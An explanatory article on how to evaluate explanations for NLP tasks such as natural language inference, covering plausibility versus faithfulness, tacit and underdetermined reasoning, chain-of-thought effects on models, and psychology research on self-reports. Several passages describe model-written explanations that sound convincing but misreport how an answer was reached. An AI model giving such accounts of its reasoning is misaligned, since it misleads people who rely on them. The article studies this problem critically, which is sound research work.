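# Judging explanations when the right reasoning is tacit or underdetermined

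## What can be asked of an explanation, and what happens without agreed reasoning

Natural language inference is the task of deciding whether one sentence (the premise) entails another (the hypothesis), contradicts it, or does neither. In one item, the premise is "A white race dog wearing the number eight runs on the track" and the hypothesis is "A white race dog runs around his yard". The dataset's label for this pair is contradiction, and an annotator gave the reason in their own words: "A race track is not usually in someone's yard." An explanation in this sense is a statement offered as the reason an input received a given answer. *Teach Me to Explain* (Wiegreffe and Marasović, 2021), a review of 65 datasets of such explanations, uses this item as an example. Researchers train models on these human reasons and also use them as the standard for judging the reasons models write.

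That second use assumes that people agree on how the answer follows, and here they may not. Another annotator could accept the label and write, "A dog cannot be in two places at once." The dataset's explanation is about where race tracks are, while this one is about where a single animal can be. Both also depend on unstated assumptions. The two-places argument works only if the track is not in the yard, and the race-track argument works only if both sentences describe the same dog at the same moment.

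Neither sentence mentions that last assumption, which comes from the way people wrote the pairs. Bowman, Angeli and colleagues (2015), in *A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference*, built the underlying collection, SNLI, by showing workers the caption of a photo without the photo. For a contradiction, the workers had to write a caption that was definitely false of the same photo, so both captions are about one scene, and very likely one dog. Without some such convention, the right label is unclear. "A boat sank in the Pacific Ocean" contradicts "A boat sank in the Atlantic Ocean" only if both sentences are about the same sinking.

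A third annotator could reject the label itself, because a yard may contain a track. The objection is reasonable, since the word "usually" in the dataset's own explanation allows for exceptions, and "unlikely" is weaker than "definitely false". Anyone who holds this view will reject every explanation of "contradiction", however well written. Disagreement over labels is not rare in SNLI. When Bowman and colleagues had about a tenth of the pairs labelled again, all five people (the pair's writer and four others) chose the same label for only 58% of them.

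### The forms explanations take

A highlight is an explanation made up of words or passages marked in the input. For the race dog, it might be "track" and "yard". A free-text explanation is in the writer's own words, so it can include facts that the input lacks, such as where race tracks usually are. In *e-SNLI*, Camburu, Rocktäschel and colleagues (2018) collected both kinds for SNLI from workers who saw the label before they wrote. A third kind, introduced with language models, is the chain of thought, the reasoning text that a model writes before its answer.

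Highlights are compact and easy to compare, but they leave out the step from the words to the label. Tan (2021), in *On the Diversity and Limits of Human Explanations*, concludes that they are evidence and do not by themselves explain anything. For example, in *LiTEx* (2025), a taxonomy of the reasons people give in natural language inference, two annotators both marked "sweatshirt" and "tank top" but for different reasons. One meant that people do not typically wear the two together, and the other that nobody wears a tank top in Alaska. There may also be nothing to mark when a label, such as "no personal attack", is justified by the absence of something, as Wiegreffe and Marasović point out.

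Commonsense question answering, the other task that comes up often in this literature, requires background knowledge that isn't in any accompanying text. For *CommonsenseQA*, Talmor, Herzig and colleagues (2018) had crowd workers write 12,247 multiple-choice questions in which the candidate answers all have the same relation to one source concept. An invented example in a similar style is "Where in a kitchen would someone put milk to keep it until Friday, in the fridge, the cupboard or the sink?"

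### Four separate questions

Suppose a program labels the race-dog item "contradiction" without reading the premise. Camburu and colleagues cite a model that was given only the hypotheses and still got 67% of SNLI's test labels right, because certain words in a hypothesis tend to go with certain labels, as "nobody" and "sleeping" do with contradiction. Suppose the program has learned to link "yard" with contradiction in the same way, and a second program, trained on human explanations, writes the reasons for the first program's labels.

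The second program's explanation is "A race track is not usually in someone's yard." Leaving the third annotator aside, this explanation is sound, because it is true and supports the answer. But it is not faithful, because it does not accurately report how the program reached the answer. It mentions the track, which appears only in the premise, and the program never used the premise. An explanation is sound only for a particular item and label. Camburu and colleagues note that "A woman is a person" correctly explains why "A woman is in the park" entails "A person is in the park", and also why the same sentence contradicts "There is no person in the park".

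Suppose the second program writes, "The premise puts the dog in a stadium, and a stadium is not a yard." A hurried reader may well accept this explanation. It is plausible, meaning only that people find it convincing, but unsound, because there is no stadium in the premise.

A faithful explanation would be, "The hypothesis contains 'yard', a word that went with contradiction in the training data." This isn't plausible, because hardly anyone would accept it as a reason why the two sentences conflict. It isn't sound either, because a fact about training data has no bearing on the dog. If a program reaches its answer through bad reasoning, a faithful explanation has to report that reasoning. *Benchmarking Faithfulness* (2023), which deals with tasks that combine images and text, warns against confusing a report of a model's decision process with the correct argument for the task.

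The remaining question is whether an explanation is useful, which depends on who is using it and for what. "Compare 'track' with 'yard' and skip the number eight" would save time for a new annotator with many similar items, even though it is false as an account of what the program did. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) lists different uses of explanations, including learning to make better decisions, checking whether the explainer has understood, assigning blame, and persuading. The report about the word "yard" is valuable to a developer who wants to repair the program, although it is worthless to the new annotator.

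Some explanations have no obvious user. *On Evaluating Explanation Utility for Human-AI Decision Making in NLP* (2024) finds no realistic application for one dataset of explained commonsense questions, arguing that people do not need the answers. An explanation of such an answer could still help someone judge the model that gave it, but this is a different use, and an evaluator who claims an explanation is useful has to say which use they mean.

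### Plausibility and faithfulness

The distinction between plausible and faithful explanations has been the most influential of these, largely because of Jacovi and Goldberg's *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020). They define plausibility as how convincing an explanation is to humans, and faithfulness as how accurately it reflects the model's true reasoning process. They complained that many researchers measured plausibility and let readers infer faithfulness. Their standard example is a text generator trained on human explanations, like the second program above. Its training pushes it towards what people find convincing but does not tie it to the model whose answers it explains.

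The mistake can be harmful. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation that the judge takes for the model's actual reasoning. A convincing but unfaithful explanation may be the worst combination, worse than an obviously poor explanation.

People can do better work with explanations than without them even when the explanations are inaccurate. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that marks random content words when its answer is right and random punctuation when its answer is wrong. Users soon trust the sensible-looking markings and distrust the odd ones, and their decisions improve, even though every marking misreports which words the model relied on. Explanations can be useful in this way as long as how good they look correlates with how often the model is right.

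They conclude from this that human judgement of an explanation's quality should play no part in testing faithfulness. People cannot see how the model reached its answer, and if they could, they would not need the explanation. They also exclude human-written labels, because these bring in what the model should have done. A person may still read an explanation to work out what it claims, but the reader's approval cannot be used to test that claim.

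Kamalov (2026), in *Faithful Explanations under Missing Modalities in Multimodal Dementia Prognosis*, applies the distinction to reports that language models wrote about a program's predictions for patients. Kamalov had hidden some of the patients' test results from the program, and some reports claimed that obtaining a missing test would, or would not, change the prediction. Kamalov tested these claims by restoring the hidden result and running the program again. The claims were correct in only 27% to 41% of cases until Kamalov added a step that checked them against the program. A clinician could not have discovered this low accuracy by reading the reports.

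Jacovi and Goldberg also argue against treating faithfulness as all or nothing. An explanation is simpler than the process it describes, so it always loses something, and the practical question is whether it is faithful enough for its purpose. More recent work tends to add usefulness as a third dimension, as Sun (2026) does in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*. These schemes often include soundness under plausibility. The stadium sentence is a reason to separate them, because whether readers accept it depends on how carefully they read, while its premise is the same for all of them.

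### Tacit and underdetermined reasoning

For some tasks, checking the reasoning is easy. To divide 91 by 7, a pupil writes that seven goes into nine once with two left over, brings down the one, and finds that seven goes into twenty-one three times, which gives 13. A teacher who gets a different answer can point to the line where the two calculations differ. The pupil may have remembered that seven thirteens are 91 and written out the steps without using them, so even here the working may not be faithful to how the pupil got the answer. But the teacher can still tell whether the working is sound, because people agree on what correct long division looks like.

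Such a standard can be missing because the reasoning is tacit, meaning that it lets someone answer correctly without being able to state how. The term goes back to Michael Polanyi, who wrote in *The Tacit Dimension* that "we can know more than we can tell" (quoted in infed's *Michael Polanyi and tacit knowledge*). The usual example is recognizing a face. Polanyi (1962) observes in *Tacit Knowing* that any description of a familiar person will fit millions of others, yet we could tell that person from all of them at a glance. The British police of the time had a file of 550 slides of facial features from which a witness could assemble a likeness, but the result was still only one clue among several.

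Polanyi thought that people could make some tacit knowledge explicit by attending to its particulars, as when a study of movement identifies what a cyclist's muscles do. But the cyclist could ride before the study and, as Polanyi says, could do so with an entirely wrong idea of how. Tan applies this to annotation, where someone who can give the right label may not be able to explain it. Most people know that one should not slap a stranger, but few could set out the moral theory behind it. Machine learning avoids this difficulty by learning from examples. The economist David Autor writes in *Polanyi's Paradox and the Shape of Employment Growth* that it infers "the rules that we tacitly apply but do not explicitly understand". A dataset can therefore have excellent labels for a task even if nobody has managed to write down the reasoning behind them.

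Reasoning can also be underdetermined, when several lines of reasoning each justify the same answer and nothing in the task selects one. The sweatshirt and tank top example shows this more clearly than the race dog example, since either annotator's reason would be enough on its own. Variation in the reasons of annotators who chose the same label is called within-label variation, and *LiTEx* gives some idea of how common it is. In that study, one trained annotator sorted the explanations of 1,002 e-SNLI items, three per item, into eight kinds, such as appeals to word meaning, to logical conflict or to everyday facts. For 61.2% of the items, the explanations fell into more than one kind.

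That figure is a rough guide. The taxonomy puts "A man cannot be both tall and short at the same time" under logical conflict and "Tall and short are not the same" under word meaning, though many people would call those the same reason. Two explanations can also appeal to quite different facts about the world and fall into the same category. Still, the count would have to be far off for the variation to be unimportant.

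Tacit reasoning mainly makes faithfulness hard to judge. Suppose a witness says, "I knew him by his chin." The chin may really be unusual, and the remark may convince the police and help them find the man. But the witness can't establish that the chin is what led to the recognition, because psychologists have found that people's reports of their own reasons can be badly wrong. With a model, an experimenter can at least change the input and see what happens to the answer. But the experimenter can't assume that a human's explanation records how the human reached an answer, or treat a model's match with that explanation as evidence of how either of them reached it. Tacit reasoning is less of a problem for judging soundness. "Milk spoils faster when it is warm" is true and supports the answer "fridge" even if nobody ever reached that answer by thinking of it.

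When the reasoning is underdetermined, annotators may know why they answered as they did, but a problem arises if a dataset keeps one person's reason as the reference explanation, the standard for judging all others. Wiegreffe and Marasović warn that a good model explanation can then lose marks only because it disagrees with the reference. For example, the good explanation "A dog cannot be in two places at once" shares almost no words with the race-dog reference, while the false explanation "The premise says that a race track is not in someone's yard" shares most of them. The second is false because the premise doesn't mention a yard. Collecting more references reduces the unfairness if someone has checked them, but no collection is sure to contain every good reason.

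Many items have both problems. People probably see "fridge" straight away and don't choose among several good reasons until somebody asks them to write one down. The reference explanation is then one justification among many, and it may not describe how anyone, including its author, reached the answer.

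## Deciding whether a task has one line of reasoning that people can state

An evaluator usually can't tell from a dataset alone whether the reasoning behind its answers is tacit, underdetermined or neither, because a fluent reason reads much the same in every case. Four questions help to find out, and they are worth asking about a sample of items before anyone scores an explanation:

1. Can people who do the task well state a rule that lets others do it?
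2. Does putting the reasoning into words make performance worse?
3. Do people who agree on the answer give different reasons?
4. Do people disagree on the answer itself?

Psychologists have studied the first two questions for decades, using letter strings, faces and day-old chicks. For the other two, an evaluator only needs several people to answer the same items separately and write down their reasons.

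### Stating a rule that others can use

Arthur Reber's experiments with artificial grammars, which began in the 1960s, are the best-known case of people doing a task without being able to state the rule. An artificial grammar is a set of rules for building strings of letters. In a small one made up for illustration, every string starts with a T, followed by any number of Ss (or none) and then an X. The string can end there, or add a V and repeat from the Ss. TSX and TSXVX are grammatical, but TSXSX is not, because only a V may follow an X. Participants memorize some grammatical strings without seeing the rules, then sort new strings into grammatical and ungrammatical ones. They typically do better than chance but can't explain how.

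How much participants can explain depends partly on what the experimenter asks. Dienes, Broadbent and Berry (1991), in *Implicit and Explicit Knowledge Bases in Artificial Grammar Learning*, had people report their rules freely and also judge isolated parts of strings. The reported rules could not account for how well people had sorted the strings, but the judgements of parts could. In the invented grammar, someone who feels that "XS" looks wrong will reject TSXSX without any idea of the loop that produces the strings. Perruchet and Pacteau (1990), in *Synthetic grammar learning*, argue that people have explicit knowledge of fragments and no abstract rule. If they are right, participants knew something they could state, but it wasn't the grammar. An evaluator should therefore ask annotators about small changes as well as about the general rule. For the race-dog item, the evaluator could ask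 whether the label would change if "a field" replaced "his yard" in the hypothesis.

Chick sexing is often cited as a skill that people can't put into words. Hatcheries want to separate females from males within hours of hatching. Professional sexers sort about 1,000 chicks an hour, with over 98% accuracy, by glancing at a structure the size of a pinhead. Horsey (2002), in *The art of chicken sexing*, reports that sexers often claim to have no idea how they decide. One recalled a colleague saying, "There was nothing there but I knew it was a cockerel."

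Biederman and Shiffrar (1987), in *Sexing Day-Old Chicks*, watched and interviewed a man who had sexed 55 million chicks over 50 years. They had him circle the places that mattered on 18 photographs. They noticed that the structure in those places bulged in males and was flat or concave in females. They put this on an instruction sheet that took about a minute to read. It explained where to look, compared the male shape to a ball or a watermelon, and described the female shape as flattish or pointed like an upside-down pine tree.

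After reading the sheet, novices improved from 60.5% to 84% correct on the photographs. Five professionals, with an average of 24 years of experience, scored 72% on the same pictures. Novices who got no instructions scored 59.0% on their first attempt and 54.1% on their second, so practice alone doesn't explain the gain.

Biederman and Shiffrar doubted that their novices could have matched the professionals on the job. The photographs showed mostly rare and difficult types, and the professionals were used to live birds, whose shape they could bring out by varying the pressure of their fingers. Biederman and Shiffrar also tested the rule on the same 18 pictures in which they had found it, which probably overstated its accuracy, and the two groups of novices came from different universities. Still, a gain of more than 20 points from reading one page is hard to dismiss.

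The professionals had learned from live birds and corrections, and none of them remembered seeing a simple diagram. This may be why they left the rule out of their accounts, although some did describe males as "round" and females as "pointy". An outsider who watches skilled practitioners may be able to state a rule that they can't, so their failure to explain a skill doesn't show that it will always be tacit. Part of the skill may still be impossible to state, despite the sheet's success. The professionals said they needed years to learn the rare types, and Biederman and Shiffrar suspect that for these they rely on memory of particular cases.

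A rule that works may not be the one the experts use. After instruction, though, the novices tended to miss the same pictures as the professionals. The correlation between the two groups' scores across pictures rose from 0.21 to 0.82, which suggests that both were responding to the same contour, or to something that goes with it. Horsey likewise argues that such skills depend on specific features even when they feel like seeing the whole at once. He cites experiments in which readers who had to decide whether a word named a flower sometimes accepted "rows", evidently because it sounds like "rose", although most people feel that they recognize words at a glance. This evidence suggests that professional chick sexers use the rule, but an evaluator doesn't need to know whether they do to judge whether "The bulge is round, so this is a male" is sound.

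The chick study is also a good model for this check. The evaluator gets a written rule from people who do the task well, or works one out by watching them, and gives it to one group of newcomers. A second group does the task without the rule. Both groups should work on items that weren't used to write the rule.

### When describing makes people worse

Jonathan Schooler and Tonya Engstler-Schooler (1990) showed people a video of a staged bank robbery. Some then wrote a description of the robber, while others did an unrelated writing task, such as listing US states and their capitals. Those who had described him were about 25 percentage points less likely to pick him out of a line-up. This effect is called verbal overshadowing. One explanation is that a verbal description of a face is less detailed than the visual memory and interferes with it.

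Later studies often had small samples and tended to find smaller effects. Alogna, Attaya and colleagues (2014), in *Registered Replication Report*, therefore repeated the experiment in many laboratories with a fixed protocol, which Schooler helped to write. By mistake, the protocol had people describe the robber straight after the video and then do a crossword for 20 minutes before the line-up. Across the 31 laboratories that used this order, describing the robber lowered correct identifications by only 4 points (95% confidence interval 0.9 to 7.2). Twenty-two of the laboratories then ran the intended order, in which people did the crossword first and described the robber immediately before the line-up. This time the description lowered correct identifications in every laboratory, by 16 points overall (12.1 to 20.5).

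So verbal overshadowing is real, but its size depends heavily on timing. These two experiments don't show which delay matters, because changing the order altered both the time between seeing and describing and the time between describing and choosing.

It is also unclear whether writing a description damages memory. The robber was always in the line-up, so "not present" was always a wrong answer. Among people who made an error, those who had written a description were more likely than the others to have answered "not present" rather than picked an innocent face. Alogna and colleagues point out that describing the robber may have made people less willing to choose anyone. Line-ups without the robber would help to distinguish greater caution from poorer recognition.

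An evaluator can reuse the design of the bank robbery experiment. Some annotators, chosen at random, write their reasons before answering, and the others spend the same time on unrelated writing. If the annotators who write their reasons first are less accurate, the dataset's labels should come from people who answered before they explained. The evaluator must already know the correct answers, just as the experimenters knew who the robber was.

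### The same check on language models

A model's chain of thought resembles a person thinking aloud, and it often improves the model's answers, especially in mathematics and symbolic reasoning. In *Mind Your Step (by Step)* (ICML 2025), Liu, Geng and colleagues asked whether research on people could predict when a chain of thought makes a model's answers worse. They chose six tasks on which psychologists had found that verbal thinking makes people perform worse. For three of the tasks, they expected the cause to apply to models too, for example because faces are hard for both people and models to describe in words. For the other three, they expected people and models to differ.

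The table gives their results for OpenAI's GPT-4o, as they stand in the preprint of November 2024.

| Task | Suggested reason that words hurt people | Expected to hurt models? | GPT-4o, direct answer | GPT-4o, chain of thought |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting strings from artificial grammars | Language suits complex letter patterns badly | Yes | 87.5% | 64.4% |
| Matching a face to one of five candidates | Language is too coarse for faces | Yes | 64.0% | 51.2% |
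| Learning labels for vehicles, with exceptions to the obvious rule | Explaining draws attention to simple rules | Yes | 2.9 passes needed | 12.5 passes needed |
| Spotting a logical inconsistency (pairs from SNLI) | Explaining how both statements could be true hides the conflict | No, direct answers are already near chance | 51.4% | 94.3% |
| Judging water levels in tilted cups | People do better by imagining the movement | No, models lack motor experience | 38% | 40% |
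| Choosing the best of four apartments (clearest cases) | There is too much to hold in memory | No, the model has the full text | 80% | 87% |

For the grammar task, Liu and colleagues built 100 grammars and 4,400 problems. Each problem gave the model 15 grammatical strings and one new string to classify. They made the ungrammatical strings by changing one letter in a grammatical string, and guessing would have scored 50%. Most of the models did worse with chain of thought, though their scores usually fell by much less than GPT-4o's. Llama 3.1 70B fell from 65.9% to 57.1%, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose from 65.9% to 67.7%. Liu and colleagues observe that Claude 3.5 Sonnet still scored below the 70.7% that Claude 3 Opus achieved by answering directly, but a comparison with a different model doesn't show how chain of thought affected Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

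The same caution applies to the largest drop in the paper, 36.3 percentage points. GPT-4o, answering directly, scored 94.0% on a subset of 440 problems, while o1-preview, which always reasons before answering, scored 57.7%. Other differences between the two models may explain some of the gap.

On faces, all six models did worse with chain of thought, although one drop was small enough to be chance and two models scored worse than guessing with or without it. Schooler's witnesses to the bank robbery had to remember a face, while the models received the original picture and the candidates with no distracting task in between. The researchers had also generated all five candidates from the same description of race, gender, age group, eyes and hair, so an ordinary description would fit every face equally well and could hardly help.

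The vehicle task is the clearest example of verbal reasoning misleading a model. The model went through a list of ten vehicles repeatedly, with feedback, until it labelled all ten correctly or had made 15 passes. One feature predicted the label for about 80% of vehicles, but each vehicle had a unique colour, so remembering each colour's label would solve the task after one pass. When GPT-4o answered directly, it usually labelled all ten correctly by the second or third pass. With chain of thought, it levelled off at about eight out of ten, roughly the score it would get by relying on the 80% feature alone.

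For the remaining three tasks, the preprint reports no negative effects, but the later ICML abstract calls the effects "mixed, with positive, neutral, and negative changes". The ICML wording fits the numbers better. Gemini 1.5 Pro, the best model at spotting inconsistencies when it answered directly, got worse with chain of thought on two of the three sets of statements. Llama 3.1 70B fell from 43% to 20% on the clearest apartment choices, largely because it often failed to return an answer. The human impairment didn't carry over reliably to these tasks, but chain of thought still hurt some models.

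### Newer models

Liu and colleagues compared GPT-4o with o1-preview, both models from 2024. Many newer models have a reasoning mode that an experimenter can switch on and off, which allows a fairer comparison. The tests on 2026 models use other tasks, so it is still unknown whether reasoning would lower a current model's accuracy on artificial grammars.

Reasoning can still lower scores on simple tasks with letters. In *SyntaxBench* (2026), a test of character-level tasks, Qwen3.6-27B scored 0.952 without its reasoning mode and 0.886 with it when the prompt contained four examples. Palindrome recognition was one of the tasks on which its score fell. For Gemma4-31B, the mode made almost no difference. *Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive* (2026) compares reasoning models with ordinary ones on six benchmarks. The reasoning models were more accurate on four of them but less accurate on LogiQA2.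 The paper concludes that reasoning helps where a task rewards step-by-step computation and can hurt where it mainly rewards pattern recognition. That is plausible, but it is easier to call a task "pattern recognition" after seeing the scores. LogiQA2 consists of logic questions, and many people would have predicted that the reasoning models would do better on it.

Longer reasoning went with more failures in *To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question* (2026), which covers questions about what other people believe or intend. Harder questions may cause both, but limiting the length also helped, so difficulty is probably not the whole explanation. A survey, *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026), describes a common pattern in which accuracy first rises with reasoning length and then falls.

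Apsel and Jones (2026), in *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models*, tested a broader version of the idea on models from 2024 and 2025. If reasoning in words disrupts what a model has learned from statistical patterns, it should also weaken stereotyped associations, such as pairing "Ben" with career words and "Julia" with family words. On a scale from 0 (unbiased) to 1 (fully stereotyped), reasoning cut the average score from 0.59 to 0.18 for Claude Opus 4.1 but hardly changed it for the Gemini and Llama models. Reasoning also didn't reduce associations unrelated to social groups, such as the negative connotation "cause" gets from appearing near words like "damage", so it doesn't weaken learned associations in general. Training some models to avoid stereotypes may account for part of the effect.

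### What a drop in performance shows

Performance on a task can drop with reasoning even when the task has a rule that people can state, as Liu and colleagues' tasks show. A computer generated every grammatical string from a complete set of rules, and anyone with those rules and enough time could sort the strings perfectly. The vehicle task has a one-sentence solution, which is to remember the label of each colour. The rule for palindromes is even simpler, yet Qwen3.6-27B did worse on them when it reasoned first.

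A drop shows that this way of putting things into words interfered with this person or model on this task. The words may have directed attention to the wrong features, as with the vehicles, or made a witness more cautious. Better words might help, as they did for the novices who read about watermelons and pine trees. Those novices learned where to look from a rule somebody else had worked out, whereas the witnesses had to find their own words for a face.

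If performance doesn't drop when reasoning is put into words, that is no better evidence that the words capture the reasoning. Someone who performs near chance has little room to get worse, as was the case for most of the models on logical inconsistencies. A person or model may also write down reasons without using them. Even a large gain, like GPT-4o's on that task, shows only that writing something helped, not that the text describes the reasoning faithfully.

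This check can therefore help an evaluator decide when to ask for reasons and whether to expect a person or model to perform at their best while explaining, but it can't rule out that a sound explanation exists.

### Different reasons and different answers

The last two questions are about agreement between people. Several annotators should label each item without seeing the others' answers, and each should write a reason for their own label. Showing them the dataset's label first, as e-SNLI did, would hide any disagreement over the answer.

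Two reasons that look different may be parts of one argument. One test is to imagine a fact that would defeat one reason and see whether the other survives. In the sweatshirt and tank top example, evidence that people wear tank tops in Alaska would defeat one annotator's reason but not the other's, so these are two separate lines of reasoning. In the race-dog example, a race track in the yard would defeat both reasons, so the two annotators who gave them have each stated half of the same argument. The annotator who rejects the label disputes the half about yards, which both of the others need.

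An evaluator can still have a standard when people give different reasons for the same answer. One pupil may divide 91 by 7 with long division, while another splits 91 into 70 and 21. Both get 13, a teacher can check either method, and each pupil would accept the other's working. The difficulty arises when people who accept the answer don't accept each other's reasons, or when nobody can list all the reasons that would be good enough.

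Disagreement over the answer can also mean several things. If two people sort the same letter string differently, they can check the grammar to see who is wrong. But three people might disagree about whether a joke about a colleague's accent is offensive even if they all know the facts. One finds it offensive because it mocks how someone speaks, and another because the speaker told it in front of clients. The third doesn't find it offensive, because the colleague tells the same joke. A company could adopt the rule "no jokes about accents", and newcomers could apply it consistently. But the rule would define what counts as offensive at that company without describing how the three people had judged the joke.

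It is also hard to say what would count as worse performance in such a case. *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?* (2026) compared five models' moral verdicts with and without reasoning. It measured agreement between the models on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. Agreement was 0.78 without reasoning and 0.79 with it. On the 21 scenarios the models disputed most, agreement rose from 0.08 to 0.23, though the rise might be due to chance. Even a clear rise wouldn't have shown that the verdicts had improved, since models can agree on a bad verdict.

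### Sorting tasks by the results

The table applies the four questions to five kinds of task. Entries with "probably" are expectations for the evaluator to test.

| Task | Can people state a rule that others can use? | Do words make performance worse? | Do people who agree give different reasons? | Do people disagree on the answer? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | Yes | No, written working usually helps | Sometimes, but others can check each method | Rarely, and the calculation settles it |
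| Artificial grammars | Learners mostly can't, but the experimenter can | Sometimes, in people and in some models | Probably, if people notice different fragments | Yes, but the grammar settles it |
| Face recognition | Not one that picks out a single person reliably | Yes in people, depending on timing | Probably | Yes, but the person's identity settles it |
| Natural language inference | Only in part | Unclear | Often | Often, and sometimes nothing settles it |
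| Offensiveness judgements | Only by adopting a policy | Hard to define without an agreed answer | Probably | Probably, and often nothing settles it |

Only arithmetic comes close to having one line of reasoning that people can state, and even arithmetic has a few lines that everyone accepts. For grammars and faces, an evaluator can check whether the answer is right and whether the explanation is sound, but can't assume that the explanation is faithful. For offensiveness, an explanation has to make clear whose standard it applies before anyone can judge whether it supports the label.

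Natural language inference falls in between. The convention that both sentences describe the same photo is easy to teach, but it doesn't settle how unlikely a race track in a yard must be for the label to be "contradiction".

Items within the same dataset can also differ a great deal, so an evaluator should record the results of the checks for each item, not just give the whole dataset a single verdict. If the premise is "A man is asleep" and the hypothesis is "The man is awake", almost everyone who knows the convention will choose contradiction, and an explanation can add little beyond the meanings of "asleep" and "awake". One reference explanation may be enough for that pair, but the race-dog item needs more care.

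## How accurately people report their own reasons

An evaluator can judge whether "A race track is not usually in someone's yard" is sound without knowing what the annotator was thinking. But a researcher may want to use such sentences as a record of how people solve these items, for example to check whether a model solves them the same way. That works only if annotators know why they chose a label and report it accurately. Psychologists have argued since the 1970s about how often people can do this, and the answer depends heavily on the kind of decision and on when somebody asks.

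### Reasons that leave out a cause

Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, made the best-known case for doubting that people report their own reasons accurately. In one experiment, presented as a consumer survey, they asked 52 passers-by which of four pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality, and why. The pairs were identical. From left to right, 12%, 17%, 31% and 40% of people chose each pair, according to *Right-side Bias in Choosing an Item from Identical Objects*, a later report on similar experiments. So about 21 people chose the right-most pair, compared with the 13 expected if position made no difference. Nobody gave position as a reason, and when the interviewer asked about it directly, nearly everyone denied that it had affected their choice.

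Nisbett and Wilson found this effect by accident, after failing to influence shoppers with smells. They suspected that people usually looked at everything before choosing, which would favour whatever they saw last. The preference for the right isn't universal. *Right-side Bias in Choosing an Item from Identical Objects* mentions a replication with mixed results and several studies in which people preferred the middle of a row. But the argument only requires that position influenced some of the people who denied it.

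We learn less from the experiment about the reasons people did give. A shopper may have felt that the last pair was softer and chosen it for that reason. "It felt softer" would then accurately report one step, but leave out why that pair felt softer than three identical ones. Nisbett and Wilson accept that their participants may often have been right to say that something else mattered more than the factor under study. They also accept that some shoppers may have denied the effect of position to avoid looking silly.

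Their own theory is that people answer "why" questions by working out a plausible cause, not by remembering what happened. In another experiment, 81 students memorized word pairs, such as "ocean" and "moon", and later had to name a detergent, among other things. Memorizing a related pair doubled the frequency of the expected answers, such as "Tide", from 10% to 20%. The students explained that Tide was the best-known detergent, or that they liked the box. They almost never mentioned the word pairs, although nearly all of them could remember nearly all the pairs.

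If people's reports come from shared ideas about plausible causes, a stranger should be able to guess their reasons as well as they can report them. Nisbett and Nancy Bellows tested this. Women read a long job application in which the researchers had varied five details, such as whether the applicant had an excellent academic record or had spilled coffee on the interviewer's desk. They rated the applicant on qualities such as intelligence, then said how much each detail had influenced each rating. Other women, who never saw the application, said how such details would influence them.

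For intelligence, the readers' reports correlated at 0.94 with the true effects of the details, but the observers' guesses correlated at 0.98. For how likeable, sympathetic and flexible the applicant seemed, the readers' correlations were −0.31, 0.14 and 0.11, and the observers did about as badly. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that an accurate report is evidence of self-knowledge only if it is more accurate than an observer's guess.

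That is a good test, but this experiment was a weak use of it. The correlations compare average reports with average effects, so they can't show whether any particular reader knew what had influenced her. Other psychologists reanalysed the data with different statistics and concluded that the readers had some access to their own reasons. Nisbett and Wilson also acknowledge that they chose situations where they expected people to be wrong, and that their studies don't show that people could never be accurate.

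### Defending a choice they hadn't made

The stockings experiment also doesn't show which shoppers were wrong about their own reasons, since some who chose the right-most pair would have chosen it anyway. *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome* (Johansson, Hall and colleagues, 2005) describes a method that can identify individuals who are wrong. The researchers showed 120 people 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face in each pair was more attractive. After some choices, the experimenter slid the chosen photograph across the table and asked why the person had chosen it. In three of the 15 cases, the experimenter used a card trick to hand over the other photograph instead.

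Participants noticed only 46 of 354 switches (13%) at the time. Adding every switch they claimed in later interviews to have noticed raised the total to no more than 26%. People noticed more often when they had unlimited time to choose, but the similarity of the two faces made no difference. Johansson and colleagues call this effect choice blindness. It surprised the participants too, and 84% of those who had missed every switch said they would notice if someone switched the faces on them.

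Some participants gave reasons that were clearly about the wrong face. One had chosen a blonde woman, received the photograph of a dark-haired one, and said, "I chose her because she had dark hair." Independent raters, who didn't know which reports followed a switch, found no difference in how emotional, detailed or certain the two sets of reports were. Someone who has only the written reason therefore has little chance of telling whether it had anything to do with the choice.

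Johansson and colleagues' experiment doesn't establish the "radical reading" they mention, on which made-up reasons are the norm and truthful ones the exception. The participants had good grounds to believe they were holding the photograph they had chosen, and it was natural to look at it to explain their choice. Some gave reasons that fitted only their original choice, such as a smile when the woman in the photograph they now held looked solemn. They apparently remembered something about why they had chosen, even though they hadn't noticed the switch.

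Politeness or boredom might explain some of the missed switches, but *Choice blindness in financial decision making* reports that the effect persists when researchers account for attention, engagement and social pressure. Still, the participants weren't expecting a trick, and Johansson and colleagues had no doubt that most would have spotted the switches if their task had been to look for them.

Annotators also sometimes explain, without being deceived, answers they didn't choose. In e-SNLI, workers saw the dataset's label before writing their explanations, so a worker who would have called the race-dog item neutral could still write a sound reason for "contradiction". That reason couldn't be faithful to the worker's own reasoning, which hadn't led to that label.

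### Asking during the task or afterwards

Ericsson and Simon (1980), in *Verbal Reports as Data*, replied that people give inaccurate reports when asked for information they never paid attention to. In their account, people can report what is in short-term memory, which holds the few things they are attending to or have just attended to. Somebody who multiplies 17 by 45 in their head may think of 315 (7 times 45) on the way to 765, and can say so. Adding 3 and 4 gives them no intermediate step to report, because they just remember that the answer is 7.

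When people recognize a familiar face or word, or add 3 and 4, only the result reaches short-term memory. As other skills become automatic with practice, people stop attending to the steps, so a beginner may be able to describe steps that an expert can't. This could be another reason the professional chick sexers explained their work so poorly.

The timing of the question matters because short-term memory is soon overwritten. People who think aloud during a task report what is on their minds. Ericsson and Simon argue that this may slow them down slightly but doesn't otherwise change how they do the task, at least when their thoughts are already in words. Putting visual thoughts into words may interfere with them, as in verbal overshadowing. Straight after a short task, people can still remember some of their thoughts. But if a researcher waits until the end of a long session to ask, "How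 did you do these tasks?", people have to piece together an answer from scattered memories and ideas about how such tasks should be done.

Asking for reasons can make reports less accurate, even during the task. An annotator who only has to think aloud can say "track, yard, no", but one who has to explain must find a connection between the words, which they may never have thought of before. The explanation is more informative about the item but could be less faithful to what the annotator was thinking.

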